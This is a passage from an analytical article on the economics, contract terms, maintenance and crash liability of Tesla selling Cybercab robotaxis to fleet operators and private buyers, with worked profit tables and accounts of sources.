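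Operators could also help Tesla enter cities faster. Nevada has approved up to 5,000 Tesla robotaxis over twelve months in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, but Tesla expects to deploy only about 2,500, according to Alvarez. That is four months of Cybercabs at the rate Tesla was registering them in Texas in November. In April, Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) listed Las Vegas, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando and Tampa as cities in preparation. Of these, only the three Florida cities had service by the time the Cybercab launched in September.

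With local partners, Tesla could prepare depots in ten cities at once. It would still have to map and test each service area itself, and a partner with an empty depot and a loan to repay could not speed up that work. Partners would therefore speed up expansion most in areas where the software is ready but cars, parking and staff are still needed.

Finally, a buyer takes on the risk that the cars stand idle or age badly. A robotaxi can become obsolete while it is still mechanically sound. Teslarati reports that Musk said in April that Teslas with an older computer, Hardware 3, could not run unsupervised driving software, although their owners had once expected it. In November he said that cars would stay on the current computer, AI4, and that the next one would go to the Optimus robot. This is reassuring for someone buying a Cybercab now, but those plans could change, so an operator would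 want an upgrade promise in the contract.

If buyers understood these risks, Tesla would have to accept a lower price or a smaller fee to hand them over. It gains most from buyers who can handle a risk more cheaply than it can. For example, a company that already runs vehicles at an airport may know how many passengers arrive at midnight in February and may have spare parking for the slow months. No buyer has a similar advantage in judging whether Tesla's software will improve, so it makes sense for Tesla to bear that risk.

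### Tesla's app or the buyer's own

All of this assumes the buyer's cars get their passengers through Tesla's app. A buyer might instead want to run its own service, with its own app, prices and customers. For example, a hotel group could carry guests between its properties, or a ride-hailing company could send Cybercabs to its existing users.

Tesla has not published a fleet contract, and nothing it has announced offers buyers this freedom. The heading on the form refers to "our" network. In September, Axios described a plan for entrepreneurs to put their cars on Tesla's ride-hailing service alongside Tesla's own. The agreements for individuals are stricter. Muller reports that owners may not use a Cybercab for ride-hailing or delivery without Tesla's authorization. Tesla could authorize a rival service under such a clause, and buyers could use the "other" box on the form to ask for one.

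Tesla would probably hesitate to let a buyer run its own app, because it would lose the platform fee, by far its largest source of income from the car. To replace that fee of $37.50 a day, Tesla would have to charge about $1,140 a month on top of the subscription. An operator with many loyal customers might accept that, since a flat charge costs less per trip as the car gets busier. But Tesla would probably want more than the lost fee, since it would also be helping a competitor keep those customers.

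### How the cars count toward Musk's pay

The pay award that shareholders approved in November 2025 gives Musk a personal interest in the choice. Under the agreement in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), he can earn twelve blocks of about 35 million shares each. Each block requires Tesla to reach a higher market value, starting at $2 trillion, and to meet one more of twelve operational targets. Three of those targets depend directly on cars: 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active FSD subscriptions, and a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

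| What happens to the Cybercab | Counts as a delivery | Counts as a subscription | Counts as a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla keeps it and carries passengers | Yes | No | Yes |
| A fleet operator runs it on Tesla's app | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A fleet operator runs it on a rival app | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| An individual buys it for personal use | Yes | Yes | No |

A car counts as delivered when Tesla hands it to a buyer or first puts it into service as a robotaxi, so selling a car and keeping it count equally toward the delivery target. A subscription counts only if someone other than Tesla pays for it. The robotaxi target covers cars operated "by or on behalf of the Company" as part of a transportation service. That wording seems to cover an operator's car on Tesla's app, but it fits a car on a competing app much less easily. The agreement gives an example of a single car that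 may count toward all three targets, with a subscription "paid to the Company". The board or its committee makes the final decision on how to count.

On these targets, selling to operators who use Tesla's app does only slightly better than keeping the cars. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, so selling a million Cybercabs would close about an eighth of the gap to 10 million.

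Eight of the other nine targets are instead a reason to keep Cybercabs. They require rising levels of adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit that leaves out depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on things a company owns. When Tesla sells a Cybercab, the cost of building it reduces this profit. When Tesla keeps one, it would normally spread that cost over the car's life as depreciation, which the measure leaves out. A kept car therefore looks about $24,600 more profitable than it is.

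At the costs assumed above, Musk's targets would favour keeping a car that Tesla would do better to sell. Over five years at $100 a day in fares, a kept car would add about $54,800 to adjusted EBITDA and a sold one about $51,000, again leaving aside the subscription and charging. But after the cost of building the kept car, Tesla would have made only about $30,000 from it.

The distortion matters only when fares are between about $97 and $115 a day per car, and Tesla is far from reaching the targets anyway. Its adjusted EBITDA was about $15.5 billion in the four quarters to March 2026, and the lowest target is $50 billion. Even at $150 a day in fares per car, Tesla would need to run more than a million of its own Cybercabs to close that gap with their earnings alone.

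## The doubt that a profitable robotaxi would be for sale

Four days after Tesla put up its form for fleet operators, Lambert gave a blunt reason to ignore it: if a Cybercab fleet made good money, Tesla would keep every car. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Tesla wants to make as much profit as it can.
2. Tesla builds the Cybercab and controls the software, the app, the fares and how they are split, so it could run any Cybercab itself.
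3. If a Cybercab earned something like the $30,000 a year that Musk once promised owners, Tesla would make more by keeping it than by selling it.
4. Tesla is offering Cybercabs to fleet operators.
5. So a fleet operator should not expect a Cybercab to earn that kind of money.

Lambert writes, "Companies don't outsource money machines. They outsource risk." On this view, the buyer pays for the car and bears its depreciation, while Tesla books the sale and keeps the software margin and a cut of every fare.

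Musk himself once argued for the third step. According to *解密 Cybercab* (周, 2026), he said in July 2019 that Tesla would stop selling cars once it had solved self-driving, because it would make more money operating them.

Futurism's *Loss Leader*, which draws on reporting by The Information, describes an internal Tesla analysis that found the Cybercab unlikely to sell well or become profitable. Rohan Patel, formerly of Tesla, said the company had "lots of modeling" in which robotaxis were slow to recover their cost. A robotaxi with a slow payback could still become profitable eventually. The modelling also predates the first Cybercab rides, so it shows what some people at Tesla expected rather than what the cars earn.

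### Earlier buyers who waited for fares

Lambert's distrust comes partly from what happened to people who bought ordinary Teslas. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. Owners later paid up to $15,000 for the FSD software, some of them hoping for the taxi income Musk had promised through the Tesla Network. Electrek complained that Tesla still left these owners out when it invited companies to buy fleets in September 2026.

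Their cars, unlike the Cybercab, still need a driver's supervision, so their experience is weak evidence about whether a robotaxi makes money. But it shows the danger of paying Tesla up front for income that depends on what Tesla does later.

Lambert's main example is MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company. By his account, it bought more than 4,000 Teslas because it believed they would hold their value and eventually earn robotaxi income. Tesla then spent two years cutting the price of new cars, and used Teslas lost value about three times as fast as the wider used-car market. Lambert writes that MisterGreen went bankrupt in December 2025 and its bondholders lost their entire investment.

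MisterGreen may not have gone bankrupt. Electrek's *Tesla rental fleet that bought into Elon Musk's self-driving lies goes bankrupt* says in its opening sentence only that the company was "reportedly facing bankruptcy." MisterGreen promised suppliers full payment and told them "There is no insolvency" in *Transition of Leasing Contracts to Rebel Lease B.V*. It was winding down after finding no buyer willing to take on its debts, according to New Mobility News' *Tesla residual values sink Dutch single-brand leasing firm MisterGreen* (2025). Rebel Lease agreed to take the Dutch and Belgian cars, and Van Mossel (2025) announced that it would take about 600 more in Germany.

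The investors' losses were serious whatever the legal label. Private individuals had invested more than €20 million, and many had gone months without interest. The banks, including ING and ABN Amro, also expected to lose money.

MisterGreen's *Annual Report 2023*, which the directors signed only in September 2025, shows a loss of €47.6 million on revenue of €49.1 million. Most of the loss was a €41.3 million write-down of the cars the company had out on lease, because second-hand Tesla prices had fallen. That is about €9,000 for each of its 4,555 contracts. Rising interest rates cost it another €2.3 million. MisterGreen had started the year with only €14.5 million of its own capital, and ended it with €147 million in long-term debt on top of its bonds. It stopped paying interest on the bonds in December 2024, and by September 2025 it was reportedly auctioning dozens of cars a week, according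 to NL Times' *Tesla leasing firm in crisis after losing €41.3 million in value* (2025).

MisterGreen's directors hoped that FSD would raise the value of their cars or slow its fall. They said they chose Tesla partly for its readiness for self-driving, along with its batteries and charging network. But the company's revenue came from leases, and the directors did not list missing robotaxi income among the causes of its failure. MisterGreen was heavily indebted, and about 99% of its fleet came from Tesla, which then cut its prices. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about robotaxi fares and much better evidence about the risk of borrowing to buy a fleet whose resale value Tesla can lower overnight.

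If a price cut lowered the Cybercab's resale value, that would matter less to an operator that planned to run each car until it wore out than it did to MisterGreen. But competitors could then buy the same car for less and charge lower fares, and a fleet that a bank had accepted as security would be worth less than the loan.

Bigger companies with more varied fleets had the same trouble with Teslas. Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that Hertz had announced plans in 2021 to buy 100,000 of them, but the deal soured as resale values fell sharply. In January 2024 Hertz decided to get rid of 20,000 electric cars, and the German rental company Sixt had already said it would drop Teslas. Carmakers responded by sharing the risk. In February 2024, a McKinsey partner told Fortune (2024) that all makers of electric cars were offering leasing companies buyback guarantees.

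A fleet operator could ask Tesla for the same thing, a guaranteed price at which Tesla would buy the Cybercabs back after three years. Tesla's answer would be better evidence of its confidence in the car than its willingness to sell is.

Some buyers interested in the new offer could hardly bear the risk. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleets are the new crypto treasury for zombie companies*, describes KIDZ AI, a children's coding school that switched to holding the cryptocurrency Solana. The company is worth $2.4 million and wants 500 Tesla robotaxis, which would cost about $15 million at $29,990 each.

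### When a company sells something that makes money

The third step is false as a general rule. A hotel chain may earn its income from fees while an investor owns the building, and airlines fly many planes that belong to leasing companies. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 asked Lambert's question about the personal-use sales in November. Its article *如果Cybercab真能赚钱，特斯拉为什么要卖给你* (2026) compares Tesla to the aircraft business and to companies that sell charging posts and then collect service fees. The article concludes that Tesla must have worked out that selling the cars is more profitable than running them, because it can collect its monthly fee without the risks of operating them.

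The aircraft comparison offers a buyer limited reassurance, because a Cybercab owner would bear more risk than an aircraft leasing company. The leasing company usually collects a fixed rent, while the airline bears the risk of empty seats. If the airline fails, the leasing company can place the plane with another one. The owner of a Cybercab on Tesla's app would bear the risk of empty seats and could not move the car to another network without Tesla's agreement.

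Companies give up profitable assets for a few understandable reasons, and they apply to Tesla unevenly.

Shortage of capital is the weakest of these reasons to sell, at least until Tesla builds toward a million robotaxis. *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit* (Veiga, 2026) reports that research spending helped reduce second-quarter net income to $1.11 billion, but Tesla still doesn't have to sell $30,000 cars to stay in business.

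Local management is a better reason to sell, because an owner has more at stake than a contractor. 虎嗅网 argues that regulation and operations hold Tesla back, rather than money or factory capacity, and that private buyers bring parking spaces and patience. The parking spaces would help, but patience is worth less because selling a car does nothing to open a new city.

Tesla also has a good reason to shift risk to buyers, as Lambert says. Nobody knows how long a Cybercab will last in taxi service or how far fares will fall once Tesla and Waymo have thousands more cars on the road. The offer is bad if the buyer pays as though that risk were small.

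Finally, a company may sell a few of its products in order to learn, which is how Moravy explained the first customer deliveries. Dow noted that Musk's plan to keep most Cybercabs is hard to reconcile with the invitation to fleet operators. The plan is also hard to reconcile with Lambert's argument, in which Tesla pushes hundreds of thousands of cars onto buyers. If selling a Cybercab suggests that Tesla doubts what the car will earn, keeping most of them suggests that Tesla is confident in their earnings.

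A narrower worry remains, and it is harder to answer. Tesla could keep its own cars where they earn the most and sell cars for places where it has doubts. An outside buyer would have trouble telling which places those were, because it lacks Tesla's data on how many people open the app in each part of each city, how long they wait and what they pay. A robotaxi fleet could therefore be profitable overall while the cars for sale were poor investments.

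If a Cybercab left its owner $30,000 a year for five years, before counting the cost of the car, a buyer who wanted a 15% annual return would pay about $100,000 for it. Tesla would then have no reason to charge $29,990 unless it planned to collect the difference in fees. So a fleet operator offered a low price should expect either lower earnings or a larger platform fee. The $29,990 price doesn't include the right to carry paying passengers, and Tesla may charge more for cars that have it.

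### A buyer's yearly result

Whether the car is a good investment at that price depends on a short sum:

*Yearly profit = paid miles × fare per mile × (1 − platform fee) − all miles × running cost per mile − fixed costs*

The fixed costs are the easiest to calculate. Writing off the $29,990 purchase price over five years, with no resale value, costs $5,998 a year. The Autonomy Subscription, at $299 a month, adds $3,588, for a total of $9,586 a year before insurance, cleaning, charging and depot space. Potter notes that the purchase price includes the first month of the subscription, which saves $299 once. Both prices are for personal use, and Tesla's terms for fleets may differ.

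Estimates of the running costs vary widely. 虎嗅网's *无方向盘的特斯拉 Cybercab，开进真实世界* (2026), citing calculations by Dolphin Research and JPMorgan, puts insurance at 20 to 35 cents a mile and depot work, cleaning and upkeep at 15 cents. Its estimate of the total is 49 to 90 cents a mile, though it also cites a range of 37 to 60 cents from investment banks. Musk's goal is 20 cents. The later 虎嗅网 article reports that Taneja, the finance chief, was asked in October whether Tesla had reached 30 cents and said it had not.

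Charging is cheap by comparison. The Cybercab uses about a sixth of a kilowatt-hour per mile, so electricity at an assumed 30 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 5 cents a mile. With the lower insurance figure, running costs total 40 cents a mile.

Fares are less certain. Schock (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab startet in Austin*, an article on a German smart-home site, gives the standard Model Y fare as $3 plus $1.40 a mile. A trip that cost $12.10 in a Model Y cost $7.77 in a Cybercab. The trip was 6.5 miles long by that formula, so the Cybercab passenger paid about $1.20 a mile.

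Short trips can bring in far more per mile. On the first afternoon of public Cybercab rides in Austin, the app quoted $12.15 for 2.5 miles, or $4.86 a mile, according to 周. Uber quoted $7.96 for the same trip and promised a car within ten minutes, while the wait for a Tesla was 40 to 50 minutes. Tesla's standard formula would have given $6.50, so the higher quote probably reflected the launch-day rush. A fare of $2 a mile is a reasonable middle value for a car that makes mostly short trips, but generous for one that makes long trips.

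A robotaxi also drives without passengers, to the next pickup or back to the depot. Without a current figure from Tesla for these empty miles, the best guide is the model behind Musk's 2019 promise, which DoNews' *买Cybercab年赚3万美金？* (2026) sets out. Tesla assumed that half of all miles would be empty. It also assumed a fare of $1 a mile, costs below 18 cents a mile, and 90,000 miles a year for 11 years. A New York taxi, usually with two drivers working in shifts, covers about 70,000 miles a year.

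| Input | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the car | $5,998 a year | Personal-use price; five-year life and no resale value assumed |
| Autonomy Subscription | $3,588 a year | Personal-use fee |
| Insurance | 20 cents a mile | Low end of the range in 虎嗅网 |
| Depot, cleaning and upkeep | 15 cents a mile | 虎嗅网 |
| Charging | 5 cents a mile | Assumed electricity price |
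| Distance | 150 miles a day | Assumption |
| Empty miles | Half of all miles | Tesla's 2019 model, from DoNews |
| Fare | $2 per paid mile | Assumption |
| Platform fee | 30% | Top of the range Musk gave in 2019 |

With these inputs, the car carries passengers for 75 miles a day and takes in $150. That is $54,750 a year in fares, of which the owner keeps $38,325. Driving 54,750 miles costs $21,900. After this and the fixed costs, the owner has about $6,800 left.

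That would be a good return on $29,990, about 32% a year over the five years. The estimate leaves out interest, tax, the owner's staff and days when the service is down. Borrowing the whole price at 6% would add about $960 a year in interest. The estimate may also count some upkeep twice, since the personal subscription includes routine maintenance.

The assumed distance is plausible but not low. Tesla's announced mileage rose by about 8 million miles between the end of September and December 2. Spread across the roughly 1,300 Tesla robotaxis that Robotaxi Tracker counted at the end of that period, that is just under 100 miles per car per day. The true figure could be higher because the fleet was smaller for most of that time, or lower because the total may include supervised or test miles.

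A comparison with Waymo is less encouraging. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week nationally as Tesla. Waymo had about 4,000 cars, and by mid-November Tesla had about a third as many registered in Texas alone. A registered Tesla robotaxi therefore probably drove less than half as many miles a week as a Waymo car, although many of the registered Teslas may not have entered service yet.

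Optimists assume much busier cars. In a calculation that circulated on Chinese social media, which 周 repeats, a Cybercab earns 60 cents a mile over 50,000 productive miles a year, enough to pay for itself in twelve months. The owner in the example above also earns 60 cents per paid mile, after keeping $1.40 of the fare and spending 80 cents on driving that mile and an empty one. But 50,000 miles a year requires 137 paid miles a day, nearly twice as many as in the example, and the calculation leaves out the subscription.

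The financial analyst Cern Basher goes further. In his model, described in Tesla North's *Tesla Cybercab Math* (2026), $6,000 in savings could become a fleet of more than 300 Cybercabs within three years. The owner puts $5,000 down on the first car, borrows the rest at 6% and spends all the profit on more cars. Basher assumes that each car carries passengers for 30% of the day, which he calls conservative. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that would be about 144 paid miles a day.

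To get from one car to 300 in 36 months, the fleet has to grow by 17% every month. So each car must earn about $860 a month after its loan payment, and the 300th must carry as many passengers as the first. With that much borrowing, a few bad months could leave the owner unable to make the payments, which is close to what happened to MisterGreen.

### How far the car has to drive

The table gives the number of paid miles a day an owner needs to break even. The first two results columns assume running costs of 40 cents a mile. The last assumes 20 cents, which is more optimistic than Musk's goal, because his figure is supposed to cover everything and this one leaves out the car and the subscription.

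| Fare per mile | Platform fee | Half of miles empty | A third of miles empty | Half empty, running costs of 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | Never | 263 | 88 |
| $1 | 50% | Never | Never | 263 |
| $2 | 30% | 44 | 33 | 26 |
| $2 | 50% | 131 | 66 | 44 |

At a fare of $1 a mile and the higher running costs, the owner of a car that drives half its miles empty loses money on every trip, keeping 70 cents per paid mile after a 30% fee and spending 80. If only a third of the miles are empty, the owner can in theory break even at 263 paid miles a day, or about 394 miles in total. Tesla's service in Austin runs from 6 a.m. to midnight, so the car would have to average 22 miles an hour for all 18 hours without stopping for passengers or to charge.

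At $2 a mile and a 30% fee, a Cybercab would break even with only 44 paid miles a day, perhaps a dozen short trips. A 50% fee would triple that to about 130 paid miles. If the car drove half its miles without passengers, it would then have to cover 263 miles a day, close to its full range.

The actual Cybercab fare of about $1.20 is much closer to the bad end. With a 30% fee and half the miles empty, the owner would clear 4 cents per paid mile. Covering the fixed costs would then take more than 650 paid miles a day, which no car can drive on city streets.

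### What a fare cut or a shorter life would do

Each row below changes one thing in the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Owner's yearly result |
|---|---|
| None | $6,800 |
| Fare falls by 10%, to $1.80 | $3,000 |
| Fare falls to $1.20 | −$8,500 |
| Platform fee rises to 50% | −$4,100 |
| Insurance costs 35 cents a mile | −$1,400 |
| Car lasts three years | $2,800 |
| Subscription falls to $115 a month | $9,000 |
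| A third of miles are empty, with the same number of paid miles | $12,300 |

A 10% fare cut takes away more than half the owner's profit, because costs stay the same. The owner breaks even at $1.64 a mile, which is only slightly below the $1.71 that 虎嗅网 gives as the cost of ride-hailing with a human driver, and above its figure of $1.43 for Waymo. So an owner paying these charges could do little to win passengers with low fares, which are supposed to be the Cybercab's great advantage.

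Tesla could cut fares without reducing its own income. If it lowered them from $2 to $1.60 a mile and passengers rode 25% more, the car would still take in $150 a day and Tesla's 30% share would stay the same. But the owner would pay for 25% more driving, and the owner's yearly profit would drop from $6,800 to about $1,400.

A three-year life, which would cost the owner $4,000 a year, is a realistic possibility. New York taxis are usually scrapped at about 200,000 miles, according to DoNews, and the car in the example would reach that in about three years and eight months. Electric drivetrains may last longer, and the 11-year life Tesla assumed in 2019 would raise the profit to about $10,100 a year. But the car would have to cover some 600,000 miles, and its computer, sensors and cabin would have to last as long as the battery.

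According to 虎嗅网, Musk thinks the subscription fee should be close to the roughly $115 a month that other Tesla owners pay for FSD and connectivity. That would save the owner $2,208 a year, but a fare cut of 12 cents a mile would more than cancel out the saving.

### Who gains when Tesla sells

The same figures can test Lambert's third step directly. Assume that a Cybercab costs Tesla $24,600 to build, that Tesla has the same running costs as an outside owner, and that either of them would find the same passengers. Spreading the cost of the car and the margin on the sale over five years gives these yearly results:

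| Fare per mile | Tesla's profit if it keeps the car | Tesla's income if it sells the car | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | $6,000 | $14,500 | −$8,500 |
| $2.00 | $27,900 | $21,100 | $6,800 |

At $1.20 a mile, the Cybercab makes money for Tesla but loses money for a buyer. Lambert's conclusion is therefore too simple, because a profitable car can still be a bad purchase. His warning holds up well, though, because Tesla's income and the buyer's profit or loss always add up to what Tesla would have made by keeping the car. Whenever Tesla does better by selling, the buyer loses money.

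Tesla and the buyer can both gain from a sale only if the buyer does something better or more cheaply than Tesla. For example, a company that already has parking and cleaning staff might run the car for 30 cents a mile instead of 40. At a fare of $1.60, it would make about $4,600 a year from each car, and Tesla would earn about $800 a year more than if it kept the car. A buyer with ordinary costs would lose about $800 a year on the same car.

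## What a buyer would control, and who answers for a crash

The fares a Cybercab could earn matter little to an owner who cannot sell the car or finds that it will not move. Tesla has not published a contract for fleet operators, so the best available guide is the purchase and subscription agreements it offered individuals in November 2026. Tesla wrote these for people who would ride in their own cars, and a fleet contract would have to differ, but they show what control Tesla wants to keep over a Cybercab after selling it.

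### The November terms

*Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers, but it won't move* (TechSpot, 2026) and *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (EconoTimes, 2026) add terms to those that Muller reported. A few details in the table are less certain because they come only from *Cybercab kaufen* (Schock, 2026), an AI-assisted German summary of Klender's report, *Tesla Cybercab ownership will come with plenty of strings attached* (2026).

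| Term for individual buyers | Source |
|---|---|
| The car may not operate without the Autonomy Subscription, which covers software, connectivity, remote support, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires | Muller, EconoTimes |
| Tesla may raise the subscription price on 30 days' notice and refunds nothing for part of a month | TechSpot |
| Tesla may change the service areas, and owners' areas may differ from those of Tesla Robotaxi | EconoTimes |
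| Owners may not sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission; the penalty is at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely | Muller |
| Tesla has a right to buy the car back at a market value that it sets itself | Schock |
| Repeated safety or misuse violations can suspend autonomous driving for a week | Schock |
| Owners generally may not lend the car unless they ride along, though Tesla can allow exceptions in its app | Muller |
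| Owners need Tesla's authorization for ride-hailing, delivery or rental use | EconoTimes |
| Only Tesla or an authorized provider may wrap the car, tint its windows or change its wheels | Schock |

A company that accepted these terms for 500 Cybercabs would pay $15 million for the cars at the personal-use price. If it borrowed $12 million of that at 6% over five years, it would owe the bank about $232,000 a month. It would also owe Tesla about $150,000 a month in subscriptions.

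### What the bank could sell

A bank that lends against vehicles expects to seize and sell them if the borrower stops paying. To sell Cybercabs, it would need Tesla's permission, and the new owner would need a Tesla subscription before the cars would move. If Tesla refused either, the cars would be worth little more than their parts.

The $50,000 penalty is larger than the price of the car. For all 500 cars, it would total $25 million. A bank that never signed the agreement might not owe the penalty, but Tesla could still disable the cars.

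Tesla's right to buy the cars back would not reassure a lender either. Other makers of electric cars have offered leasing companies buyback guarantees, which require the maker to buy even when used prices have collapsed. Tesla could choose to buy only when the cars were worth more than its own valuation. After two years the company in the example would still owe the bank $7.6 million. If Tesla then valued the cars at $12,000 each and bought them all, the company would receive $6 million and have to find the other $1.6 million itself.

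Tesla may be willing to drop the resale ban. Electrek reports that Tesla put a nearly identical clause in its Cybertruck agreement in late 2023, covering the first year of ownership, and later dropped it. That clause, which Teslarati quotes, let Tesla seek a court order to stop the transfer, or claim $50,000 or the sale price, whichever was greater. Early Cybertrucks were selling second-hand for $200,000 or more, so Tesla had a reason to stop buyers reselling them for a quick profit. If the Cybercab clause serves the same purpose, Tesla will need it less once the cars are plentiful.

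Dropping the ban would not be enough for a bank, however, because the second owner of a Cybercab would still need Tesla to switch on the software. Someone who bought a Cybertruck against Tesla's wishes could drive it without Tesla's help.

So the bank would want promises directly from Tesla. Most importantly, Tesla would have to agree to transfer the subscription to any buyer who met conditions fixed in advance. It would also have to warn the bank before disabling cars over a missed payment, and give the bank time to pay. Lenders to power plants and toll roads often sign similar agreements with the companies their borrowers depend on. Without one, a bank would probably lend much less or demand other property as security.

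### When and where the cars could earn

Under the subscription terms, an owner who keeps using the service after a change has accepted it, according to TechSpot. A private owner who objects can stop using the car, but a company with 500 cars and a loan would have to keep them running. A $100 increase in the monthly fee would cost it $600,000 a year, about 18% of the $3.4 million it would earn if each car cleared $6,800, as in the earlier example. The company would need a fixed price, or a cap on increases, for at least as long as the loan.

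A suspension would hurt the company much faster. If all 500 cars stopped for a week, it would lose $525,000 in fares at $150 a day per car, while loan payments and subscriptions for the week would come to about $89,000. Potter describes a broad power to suspend autonomous driving when an owner violates the agreement. Whether Tesla counted violations by car or by account would matter a lot to a fleet, because passengers the company had never met could commit them. Under a workable contract, Tesla would count violations by car and could ban the passenger instead of stopping the car.

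The company should not try to take away Tesla's power to stop cars that may be unsafe, but it could reasonably ask Tesla to stop charging the subscription while those cars are off the road.

Tesla's control of the map creates a different risk. A company might sign a five-year lease on a depot near the edge of a service area and then find that its cars could no longer drive there. Tesla could also give owners a smaller map than its own cars use, perhaps keeping the airport for itself. A fleet operator would want the same map as Tesla's fleet, and compensation if Tesla closed the area around its depot.

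Tesla would have to remove the limits on lending and commercial use entirely, because a fleet operator would breach them by carrying paying passengers. TechSpot describes the terms as ruling out even Tesla's own ride-hailing network, while EconoTimes describes a requirement for authorization. Both accounts could be correct if Tesla has not yet authorized anyone. Permission would also have to last as long as the operator's bank loan. If Tesla could withdraw it at any time, the operator could lose the income it needs to repay the bank.

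The authorization clause also mentions third-party platforms, so a fleet contract could let an operator move its cars to another app if Tesla raised its platform fee. The ban on unauthorized wraps is a smaller problem, but a hotel group would need Tesla's approval to put its name on the doors.

Fleet operators might like to keep the included maintenance, but they would need deadlines for it, because a car that waits two days for a tire loses $300 in fares, probably more than the tire costs. Alternatively, Tesla could charge operators a lower subscription and let them use their own mechanics.

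### Looking after a car that nobody can steer

MarketScale points out that removing the driver also removes the usual way to recover a stuck car. Tesla relies on remote staff and field teams to recover its own Cybercabs.

eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports on a letter in which Tesla explained its remote driving to Senator Ed Markey. Tesla's own employees do the work from Austin and Palo Alto. They can take control of a robotaxi only when it is moving at 2 miles an hour or slower, and can then drive it at up to 10. That is fast enough to clear an intersection, but bringing a car back from six miles away would take 36 minutes.

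If remote driving fails, someone has to go to the car. First responders may have to push it and turn the front wheels by hand, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs*. Unless the car is in neutral or tow mode, pushing it can overheat the motor and put them at risk of an electric shock.

Firefighters and police also depend on Tesla for simpler tasks, such as immobilizing a Cybercab and opening its hood. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* lists a 24-hour support line. Its *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) tells crews to call that line and ask staff to immobilize the car, then block it in on every side, where its cameras can see the obstacles, and chock the wheels. Opening a door should also stop the car from driving itself, but the guide tells crews to wait for a Tesla representative to confirm this before doing much else.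 Tesla's staff can unlock the doors and open the hood remotely. If the hood does not open, Tesla sends a "Rapid Response" team.

An officer who wants to move the car a short distance has to ask Tesla for control of it, according to Tesla's *Cybercab rescue sheet*. The officer also has to contact Tesla to check the car's registration or insurance. That works while Tesla owns the fleet, but Tesla would need up-to-date details from the owner of any car it sold.

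| Task | Tesla's own Cybercabs today | Cybercabs sold for personal use | A plausible split for a fleet operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Tesla | Tesla, through the subscription | Tesla |
| Towing and roadside recovery | Tesla | Tesla, through the subscription | Either |
| Support line for first responders | Tesla | Probably Tesla | Tesla, with a local contact at the operator |
| Routine maintenance | Tesla | Tesla, through the subscription | Either |
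| Cleaning, charging and parking | Tesla | Owner | Operator |

An outside operator could hardly take over remote driving, because that requires access to Tesla's software. Roadside recovery is the job it would most want to share. If, for illustration, a Cybercab needed someone to come out to it once every 10,000 miles, a person who rides 30 miles a day would need help about once a year. A fleet of 500 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need it seven or eight times a day.

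At that rate the operator would want its own crew and truck, and a way to put a car into tow mode without waiting for Tesla. The software that Musk said on December 3 was unfinished may give owners some of this ability. An operator in a new city would also need Tesla to train the local fire and police departments, as it did in Austin before the September launch, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026).

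### Who pays after a crash

Individual buyers must insure their own Cybercabs, although Tesla's software does all the driving. Muller reports that it is unclear how Tesla and the owner would divide liability.

After an ordinary crash, an injured person usually claims against a careless driver, and the driver's insurer pays. A Cybercab has no driver, so the injured person would probably claim against Tesla, the fleet operator, or both. A product liability claim would seek to hold Tesla responsible for a defect in the car, which could include its software. A negligence claim would seek to hold the fleet operator responsible for carelessness, such as sending out a car with worn tires. State laws differ, including on who legally counts as the car's operator.

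Suppose a fleet operator's Cybercab hits a cyclist, causing $2 million in damages. If the cameras were clean and the software failed to recognize the cyclist, Tesla should bear most or all of the claim. If the operator's cleaners had left mud on a camera, the operator would share the blame, but the cyclist's lawyer could still argue that a well-designed car would not have set off with a muddy camera. If a jury assigned 30% of the fault to the operator and the rest to Tesla, the operator would owe $600,000 and Tesla $1.4 million, although some states would let the cyclist collect more from one of them than its share.

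Liability would differ in other crashes. If one of Tesla's remote employees was driving the car, Tesla would normally answer for that employee's carelessness, much as a taxi company answers for a driver it employs. If a worn tire caused the crash, liability could depend on whether Tesla or the operator had agreed to replace it. An operator that dropped maintenance from its subscription to save money would take on more liability.

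The operator's insurer might pay the injured person first, then try to recover the money from Tesla. To recover it, the insurer would have to prove the car was defective, and Tesla holds much of the evidence. In its rescue sheet, Tesla offers crash data to police who present a warrant, subpoena or similar document. A fleet contract should give the operator and its insurer prompt access to the same data.

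The contract could also determine where Tesla and the operator resolve a dispute. Tesla's ordinary purchase agreement requires arbitration and bars class actions, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*. If Tesla used the same terms for fleets, an operator would have to pursue its claim in arbitration. The cyclist could still sue in court because they didn't sign the agreement.

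Tesla has fought hard to hold drivers responsible for crashes. CleanTechnica (2026) describes a crash in the Florida Keys in which a Tesla on Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, ran a stop sign and hit a parked car, killing one person and critically injuring another. Tesla blamed the driver. The court held the driver liable but also upheld punitive damages against Tesla. The case is only a partial guide to Cybercab crashes because Autopilot required the driver to supervise. Tesla could not blame a Cybercab passenger for failing to supervise, but it could still blame an operator for poor upkeep.

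Changing Lanes argues that robotaxi companies should always pay for crashes. That makes sense when software is at fault, because Tesla can correct it in every car and an operator cannot. It makes less sense when dirty cameras are the cause, because an operator that never paid would have less reason to keep them clean.

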